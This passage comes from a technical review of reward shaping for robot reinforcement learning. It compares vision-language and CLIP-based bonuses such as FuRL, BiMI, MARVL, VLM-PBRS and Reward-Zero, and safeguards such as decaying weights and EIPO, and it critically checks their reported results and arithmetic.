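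Thresholds can also help when a model judges success directly. In *VLAW* (2026), a fine-tuned vision-language model answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Accepting a "yes" only when its probability was above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled recordings. Müller and Kudenko's 2026 method leaves the errors in its model's judgements but limits their effect by turning the judgements into a potential.

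### What each correction requires

The original attraction of an image-text bonus was that it needed only a sentence. Each correction adds to that cost.

| Method | Text | Images or recordings prepared in advance | Needed during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuRL | One instruction | One goal image, optional | A first success, usually with help from a second agent |
| BiMI | A list of instructions | About 300 to 80,000 matched recordings for fine-tuning, plus calibration pairs | A novelty bonus for the best results |
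| MARVL | A description of each stage | 500 images from several viewpoints and a goal image for each stage | 10,000 random steps to set the threshold |
| *From Demonstrations to Rewards* | One instruction to reword | 3 to 10 demonstrations | No further correction |

FuRL needs the least preparation but depends most on the agent finding success by itself, so it suits tasks that the agent sometimes completes by accident. MARVL can guide an agent before its first success if someone can describe and picture the stages. Of the items in the table, BiMI's recordings take the most work to produce, since Huang and colleagues needed expert players or planning programs to make them.

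Computing time is a smaller concern. Huang and colleagues considered it impractical to fine-tune a large vision-language model while the agent learns. FuRL avoids most of that computation by training only two small networks, and an average run took about three hours on a workstation with one graphics card. MARVL's one-time fine-tuning took about two hours, and training then took about an hour per task.

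The extra material also makes the comparisons less even, because the agents with only a task reward or a novelty bonus received none of it. Someone who has expert recordings could train an agent to imitate them before it learns from the task reward, or add them to the experience it learns from. Fu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues did not include such an agent. For BiMI in particular, this agent would be a more demanding comparison than plain PPO, because the recordings already show how to complete the steps.

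## Experiments with bonuses that keep the task reward in charge

FuRL, BiMI and MARVL try to make the score more accurate. Another approach is to accept errors in the score but limit what the agent can gain from them. The clearest test is VLM-PBRS, which turns a vision-language model's judgements into a potential. Agents learned faster with it than with the task reward alone on five simulated robot tasks, and slightly faster on two others where the judgements were no better than chance. Two other safeguards are to reduce the bonus weight during training and to require that the bonus never lowers the task return. Both have had some success with novelty bonuses, but there is little evidence on how either works with image-text similarity.

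### A potential learned from comparisons

Müller and Kudenko do not use cosine similarity in VLM-PBRS. They ask a small vision-language model which of two camera images is closer to the goal:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without a bonus, and the program stores the camera images.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of stored images and shows each pair to the VLM with a short goal, such as "Open a drawer."
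3. The VLM describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal. It then answers 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if there is no difference.
4. A small image network r learns from the answers, using the same preference formula as the AI-feedback rewards described earlier.

The potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−r(s)))

except in a state that ends the episode, where it is zero. The agent receives the task reward plus the shaping bonus computed from this potential.

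With comparisons, the VLM does not have to score thousands of images on one consistent scale. Comparisons also save computing time, because the small network scores each frame and the VLM processes only about 5,000 queries in a run of a million steps. Comparing five pairs per round gave the worst results, while 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results.

The preference formula depends only on the difference between two values of r, so r has no upper limit. The S-shaped function keeps the potential below the success reward of 1, so the agent still gains reward by reaching the goal. Setting the final potential to zero meets the condition of the invariance proof.

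SAC learns from stored past steps, so after each round of training the program recalculates their bonuses with the new potential. Otherwise, many of the steps would still carry bonuses from an older version of the network.

The proof is also the reason for using small models. If wrong judgements can slow learning but cannot change the best policy, a smaller and less accurate VLM may be good enough. Müller and Kudenko used Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion for Franka Kitchen. Each runs on a single graphics card and was the smallest version that reliably answered in the required format.

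### Results on seven robot tasks

Müller and Kudenko trained agents for a million steps on four Meta-World tasks and three Franka Kitchen tasks, with five runs each. The agents received numerical readings of the scene, so the images affected only the bonus. Episodes lasted 500 steps in Meta-World and 280 in Franka Kitchen, even if the agent succeeded earlier. The task reward was 1 at every step when the object was in its goal position.

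The results are discounted task returns, not success rates. With γ = 0.99, an agent that opens a window after 50 of 500 steps and keeps it open scores about 60, while one that takes 100 steps scores about 36. This measure distinguishes fast from slow success, but it makes the results hard to compare with FuRL's.

With the task reward alone, an agent that succeeded by chance soon learned the best policy, but in many runs the agent never succeeded. With VLM-PBRS, agents learned the task within about 200,000 steps in every run, whether the task was to press a button or open a window. On the button task, they learned faster than agents with Meta-World's detailed hand-written reward. Agents in the kitchen also learned to open the microwave, turn a burner knob and switch on a light better with VLM-PBRS than with the task reward alone, although they learned more slowly and less reliably than on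 the button and window tasks.

These gains may be partly due to a difference in how many past steps the agents stored to learn from. The agents with only the task reward stored up to a million, while the VLM-PBRS agents kept the latest 200,000. After a first success, a smaller store soon contains a larger share of successful steps. Training an agent on the task reward alone with the smaller store would show how much this mattered.

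### Label accuracy and learning speed

To measure the VLM's accuracy, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from expert episodes and asked it about all 10,000 ordered pairs. A model that always chose the second image would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct answers | Answers choosing the second image |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | 81% |
| Open a window | 54.7% | 94% |
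| Open a drawer | 47.7% | 93% |
| Open a door | 48.5% | 89% |
| Open the microwave | 75.3% | 40% |
| Turn a burner knob | 70.2% | 41% |
| Switch on a light | 60.4% | 56% |

In the two tasks with accuracy below 50%, VLM-PBRS improved only slightly on the task reward alone. Across the other five, accuracy was a poor guide to learning speed. Agents learned to open the window quickly with 54.7% accuracy but learned the burner task slowly with 70.2%, possibly because the kitchen tasks are harder to explore. Müller and Kudenko computed the correct answers by judging the object's state first and the gripper's distance second. They gave the VLM this rule in the kitchen prompt but not in the Meta-World prompt, so the accuracy figures for the two simulators are not quite comparable.

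The preference for the second image makes the window labels look worse than they were. Judging by the figures, the VLM was right at least nine times in ten when it chose the first image. During training, the program draws the pairs in random order, so this preference does not favour any particular image. It mainly shrinks the differences in potential between images. If the VLM favours the better of two images 54.7% of the time, the best fit puts their potentials about 0.04 apart near the middle of the range. At 75.3%, the gap is about 0.24.

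Müller and Kudenko consider this flattening harmless because only the order of the bonuses matters. That is not entirely consistent with the inequality in their 2025 paper. Under that inequality, a step from a potential of 0.45 earns a positive bonus only if it raises the potential by more than 0.0045. A gap of 0.04 spread over 50 steps adds only 0.0008 per step, so the agent would receive a small negative bonus even for correct moves.

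In a more controlled experiment on the door task, a program that knew the correct answers replaced the VLM and gave wrong ones at a fixed rate. Over 20 runs at each rate, more accurate answers led to faster learning, with improvements at about 60% accuracy and above. When most answers were wrong, agents did worse at first than agents given only the task reward, but later did better, even when every answer was wrong.

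The late advantage of wrong answers cannot come from guidance towards the door. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bonus may have made exploration more efficient in general. The positive potential could do this by itself, because it acts much like the optimistic starting estimates in Wiewiora's equivalence, which encourage an agent to try new actions. The smaller store of past steps is another possible cause. Giving every non-final state the same potential of 0.45 would test the first explanation, since this bonus contains no information about the task.

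The window result also suggests that the 60% threshold does not hold in general. The program made its errors independently, whereas a VLM may be reliable on some pairs of images and nearly useless on others. An agent may learn quickly if the VLM is reliable on the pairs the task depends on, such as an open window and a closed one.

### The same judgements as a direct reward

Müller and Kudenko also compared their method with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that trains the same kind of preference network but uses the network's score as a reward at every step. For this comparison, they added the sparse task reward to RL-VLM-F, so the two methods differed mainly in whether the bonus depended on the score itself or on changes in the score.

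The direct reward did about as well as VLM-PBRS at opening the window and the microwave, but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light tasks. Where the labels were no more accurate than chance, returns fell below those of the task reward alone with the direct reward, but not with VLM-PBRS. Both methods used a store of the same size, so comparing them gives better evidence for potential-based shaping than comparing VLM-PBRS with the task reward alone.

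Müller and Kudenko attribute the failures to mistaken labels, which they say can make RL-VLM-F converge to a suboptimal policy. But finishing the task was probably still the best policy under the direct reward. According to the listed settings, the network's output lies between 0 and 1, and a finished task adds a reward of 1 per step to that bonus. If hovering idly scores 0.9 and the finished scene only 0.5, the agent receives 0.9 per step while hovering and 1.5 per step after finishing. Even if it receives no bonus on the way, hovering is better only if success is more than about 50 steps away.

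A more likely explanation is that agents with the direct reward settled on a high-scoring posture before their first success. With a potential, the agent receives a small penalty for every step it holds such a posture, which gives it an incentive to leave. This benefit of shaping does not depend on the invariance theorem.

### Using cosine similarity as the potential

The invariance proof holds for any bounded potential, so it would also cover a scaled CLIP score that drops to zero at the end of an episode, but the improvement in learning speed may not carry over. A network trained on thousands of comparisons can average out individual errors, and it tends to give similar images similar scores. Raw CLIP similarity has no such smoothing, and shaping is especially sensitive to noise.

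Because of the score's range, the agent can also lose reward for correct moves even without noise. Suppose similarity rises evenly from 0.22 to 0.28 over 50 steps, or by 0.0012 per step. At a potential of 0.25, the agent needs a rise of more than 0.0025 to earn a positive bonus. Subtracting 0.22 from every potential except the final zero would fix this by lowering the required rise to at most about 0.0006. It would not reduce the noise, and multiplying the score to make progress more visible would multiply the noise as well.

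Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors*, tested a potential based on images instead of text. It came from VIP, a pretrained model that estimates progress from the current image and a goal image. They added the shaping bonus to a success reward of 100, which was large compared with the bonus. In Meta-World, where the simulator judged success, agents reached 100% success on seven of eight tasks within 100,000 frames.

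Besides receiving the bonus, the agent imitated its own successful episodes and stayed close to a second policy. Ye and colleagues had derived that policy from generated videos, after fine-tuning the video model on ten examples per task. They report that each part of the system was important, so the main result does not measure the effect of the bonus alone. A goal image also provides more information than a sentence does.

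### Reward-Zero and its completion bonus

The reward in *Reward-Zero* also starts from a potential, but it pays the agent for the level of the potential as well as for changes in it. Zhang and colleagues define the bonus as

r = r_base + β · A(Φ) · (1 + ΔΦ)

with

A(Φ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(Φ − τ)))

ΔΦ is the rise in potential since the previous step, or zero if the potential fell. The base reward r_base can be Φ itself or the change in Φ.

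If an agent holds a posture with a constant Φ, ΔΦ is zero but A(Φ) stays positive, so the agent receives the completion bonus at every step. The invariance proof does not cover this bonus. The base reward is not potential-based either, even when it is the change in Φ, because it lacks the discount. It exceeds the proper shaping bonus by (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a small reward based on the value of Φ in the new state.

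The defaults are τ = 0.7, k = 10 and β = 0.5. At Φ = 0.7, the completion bonus is 0.25 per step, which gives an agent that hovers forever a discounted total of 25 with γ = 0.99. At Φ = 0.25, the bonus is only about 0.0055 per step. The risk of hovering therefore depends on the values Φ takes in training, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

Their definition of Φ makes the default threshold of 0.7 practically unreachable. They trained with the CLIP version from their benchmark, which is 0.7 times the current image's similarity to the goal text minus 0.3 times its similarity to the first image. Even if the current image had zero similarity to the first, its similarity to the text would have to be 1 for Φ to reach 0.7. With more typical values, such as 0.25 for the text and 0.9 for the first image, Φ is −0.095 and the completion bonus is about 0.0002 per step. The threshold probably better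 suits the other version of Φ, which compares a written caption with the goal text.

On these figures, the completion bonus would be close to zero, and nearly all the reward would come from r_base. Hovering would then be a much smaller risk than the defaults suggest, but the completion bonus could not explain faster learning. Zhang and colleagues' own tests are hard to reconcile with this. They compared β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that 0.1 performed best and most reliably, although quadrupling a negligible bonus should change little. They also call 0.1 the default in these tests, whereas the method section gives 0.5. The experiments may have used a different scale for Φ, or β may have multiplied the whole bonus. Differences between runs could also explain the result.

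Zhang and colleagues added Reward-Zero to hand-made dense rewards, so their training results leave open whether it helps with sparse rewards. The task named in their main learning curves is ManiSkill's ANYmal-C Reach, in which a four-legged robot walks to a target. Over two million steps, PPO with the bonus reached a higher success rate and total reward than PPO with the dense reward alone. With the bonus, estimates of future return and policy updates also fluctuated less.

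The higher success rate is some evidence that adding a CLIP-based bonus to a dense reward can help, at least in a task with large visual changes. The higher total reward is less informative if it includes the bonus, which the other agent did not receive. The number of runs is not stated.

Reward-Zero could keep its emphasis on the last part of a task without changing the best policy if it used β · A(Φ) as a potential and gave the agent only the discounted change in that potential, as Müller and Kudenko do with their own S-shaped function. The threshold τ would have to match the range of CLIP's scores.

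### Reducing the bonus weight during training

The experimenter can also keep the form of the bonus and reduce its weight ρ to zero during training, so that the agent finishes training on the task reward alone. In the earlier example, hovering is better whenever ρ exceeds 0.040. If ρ starts at 0.05 and falls linearly to zero over a million steps, hovering stops being the best policy after about 200,000 steps.

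Reducing the bonus weight ρ does not help an agent that has never succeeded, since the agent pursues the bonus however small ρ is. A fixed schedule can also remove the bonus just before it would have led to a success. It would be safer to keep ρ constant until the agent has succeeded several times and then reduce it.

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes agents trained with a dense exploration bonus and a success reward, which had a fixed weight of 1, 10 or 50. With a weight of 1, the bonus could dominate, and agents learned to open a faucet poorly and to slide a plate more slowly. A weight of 50 worked well for the faucet but was unstable for the plate, while 10 worked well for both. A VLM judged success in these experiments, so the success reward could also be wrong.

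No published experiment appears to have tested gradually reducing the weight of an image-text similarity bonus added to a sparse task reward. The closest test removes a vision-language model's progress estimates all at once. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) started with a household robot policy already trained by imitation. For the first 200,000 steps, they used the progress estimates to train only the network that predicts future return. After that, the policy learned from a sparse success reward and a small bonus, called self-certainty, for choosing actions confidently.

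They used Amazon's Nova Pro instead of CLIP to estimate progress. When they compared several models on recordings of near-optimal behaviour, CLIP's scores tended not to correlate with progress. Nova Pro takes two successive images and a list of subgoals. The reward is the amount by which its progress estimate exceeds the highest one so far in the episode, so the agent gets no reward for keeping the estimate high. A single false peak would block later rewards, so the program first removes estimates that stand out from their neighbours. In the sequence 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, it would discard the 0.9.

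The table gives the percentage of successful episodes. The figures in brackets also take into account how quickly the robot succeeded.

| Task | Task reward alone | With VLM warm-up | With self-certainty | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an object | 65.2 (54.7) | 68.0 (63.8) | 69.2 (60.4) | 70.7 (63.2) |
| Find an object | 85.0 (67.6) | 87.1 (77.5) | 86.7 (76.6) | 87.6 (77.7) |
| Find an object by its use | 79.7 (70.6) | 89.0 (77.1) | 89.7 (76.5) | 90.1 (78.2) |

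The warm-up alone raised success on all three tasks by 2 to 9 points. When the agent already had the self-certainty bonus, the warm-up added only 0.4 to 1.5 points. Yong and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The figures for the task reward alone are identical to those listed for an earlier system, FLaRe, so they may come from the FLaRe paper instead of a new run.

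The warm-up resembles potential-based shaping because both change the agent's early estimates of future return and leave the later reward unchanged. Ye and colleagues decided against initialising these estimates from a pretrained model because the network can quickly forget what it learned when training continues. Forgetting would limit both the harm from mistaken estimates and the benefit from good ones. The results come from a robot that could already do much of the task, so they are weak evidence about an untrained agent looking for its first success.

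In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) directly tested a novelty bonus whose weight falls during training. They gave agents a Random Network Distillation bonus in 61 Atari games and reduced its weight at a constant rate. Overall, these agents did better than agents with a fixed weight. But the agents with the falling weight also received a normalised task reward, which the ordinary fixed-weight agents did not, so the schedule may explain only part of the gain.

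The falling weight gave no advantage on the games where novelty helped most, which are the closest to the sparse tasks that image-text bonuses are meant for. The average score was 384 with either a falling or a fixed weight, and 427 with a fixed weight and a normalised task reward. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, from about 85 to more than 750.

### Requiring the agent to keep its task return

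A schedule reduces the bonus whether or not the bonus is doing harm. EIPO, a method from Chen and colleagues, instead adjusts the bonus's weight according to the agent's results. The agent maximises the task reward plus the bonus, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone.

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward and uses its return as an estimate. The mixed policy, which also receives the bonus, learns from

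r = (1 + α) · r_task + r_bonus

If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the second policy, the program raises α, which makes the task reward count for more. If it earns more, the program lowers α. Raising α from 0 to 9 changes the balance between task reward and bonus as much as reducing the bonus weight from 1 to 0.1. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from the other's episodes, which works only while they behave fairly similarly.

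Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO on a small map. The agent earned a task reward at a location near the top. A corridor at the bottom contained objects that changed position in every episode, so it always offered something new. With an ordinary novelty bonus, the corridor distracted the agent, which did worse than with the task reward alone. EIPO did better than both over five seeds. Its α fell at first, which encouraged exploration, and rose after the agent had found the task reward.

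In the Atari games, an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus had an estimated 49% chance of outscoring one with the task reward alone. With EIPO, the chance was 65% (confidence interval 62% to 67%). EIPO also had a 59% chance of outscoring an agent with the falling weight. In a smaller set of games, it did better than fixed weights that Chen and colleagues chose separately for each game.

Most of this improvement seems to come from avoiding harm in games that need little exploration. On the games where novelty helped most, EIPO averaged 436, compared with 427 for the fixed weight with a normalised task reward, a negligible difference given how wide the intervals are. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used another novelty bonus, possibly because its settings suited the first one.

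Chen and colleagues suggest that EIPO could work with other added rewards, but they tested only novelty bonuses. FuRL, BiMI, MARVL and Reward-Zero do not use a constraint like EIPO's. FuRL comes closest, because its second agent learns from the task reward alone and shares control of the arm. However, FuRL's bonus weight stays the same even if the agent trained with the bonus earns less task reward than the second agent.

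With a sparse reward, the constraint has no effect until one of the policies succeeds. Before then, both have a task return of zero, so α does not change. An arm stuck in a corner with a high similarity score would satisfy the constraint. If the second policy then opened the door by chance and learned to repeat it, α would rise and the mixed policy would have to learn to open the door too. The constraint is therefore most useful against hovering that persists after the first success. Experimenters have not yet clearly observed this kind of hovering with image-text bonuses.

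The constraint would also be harder to satisfy with a similarity bonus than it usually is with a novelty bonus. A novelty bonus mostly shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, so its conflict with the task reward fades by itself. The similarity score for a given posture stays the same for the whole run, so α would have to stay high enough to outweigh it.
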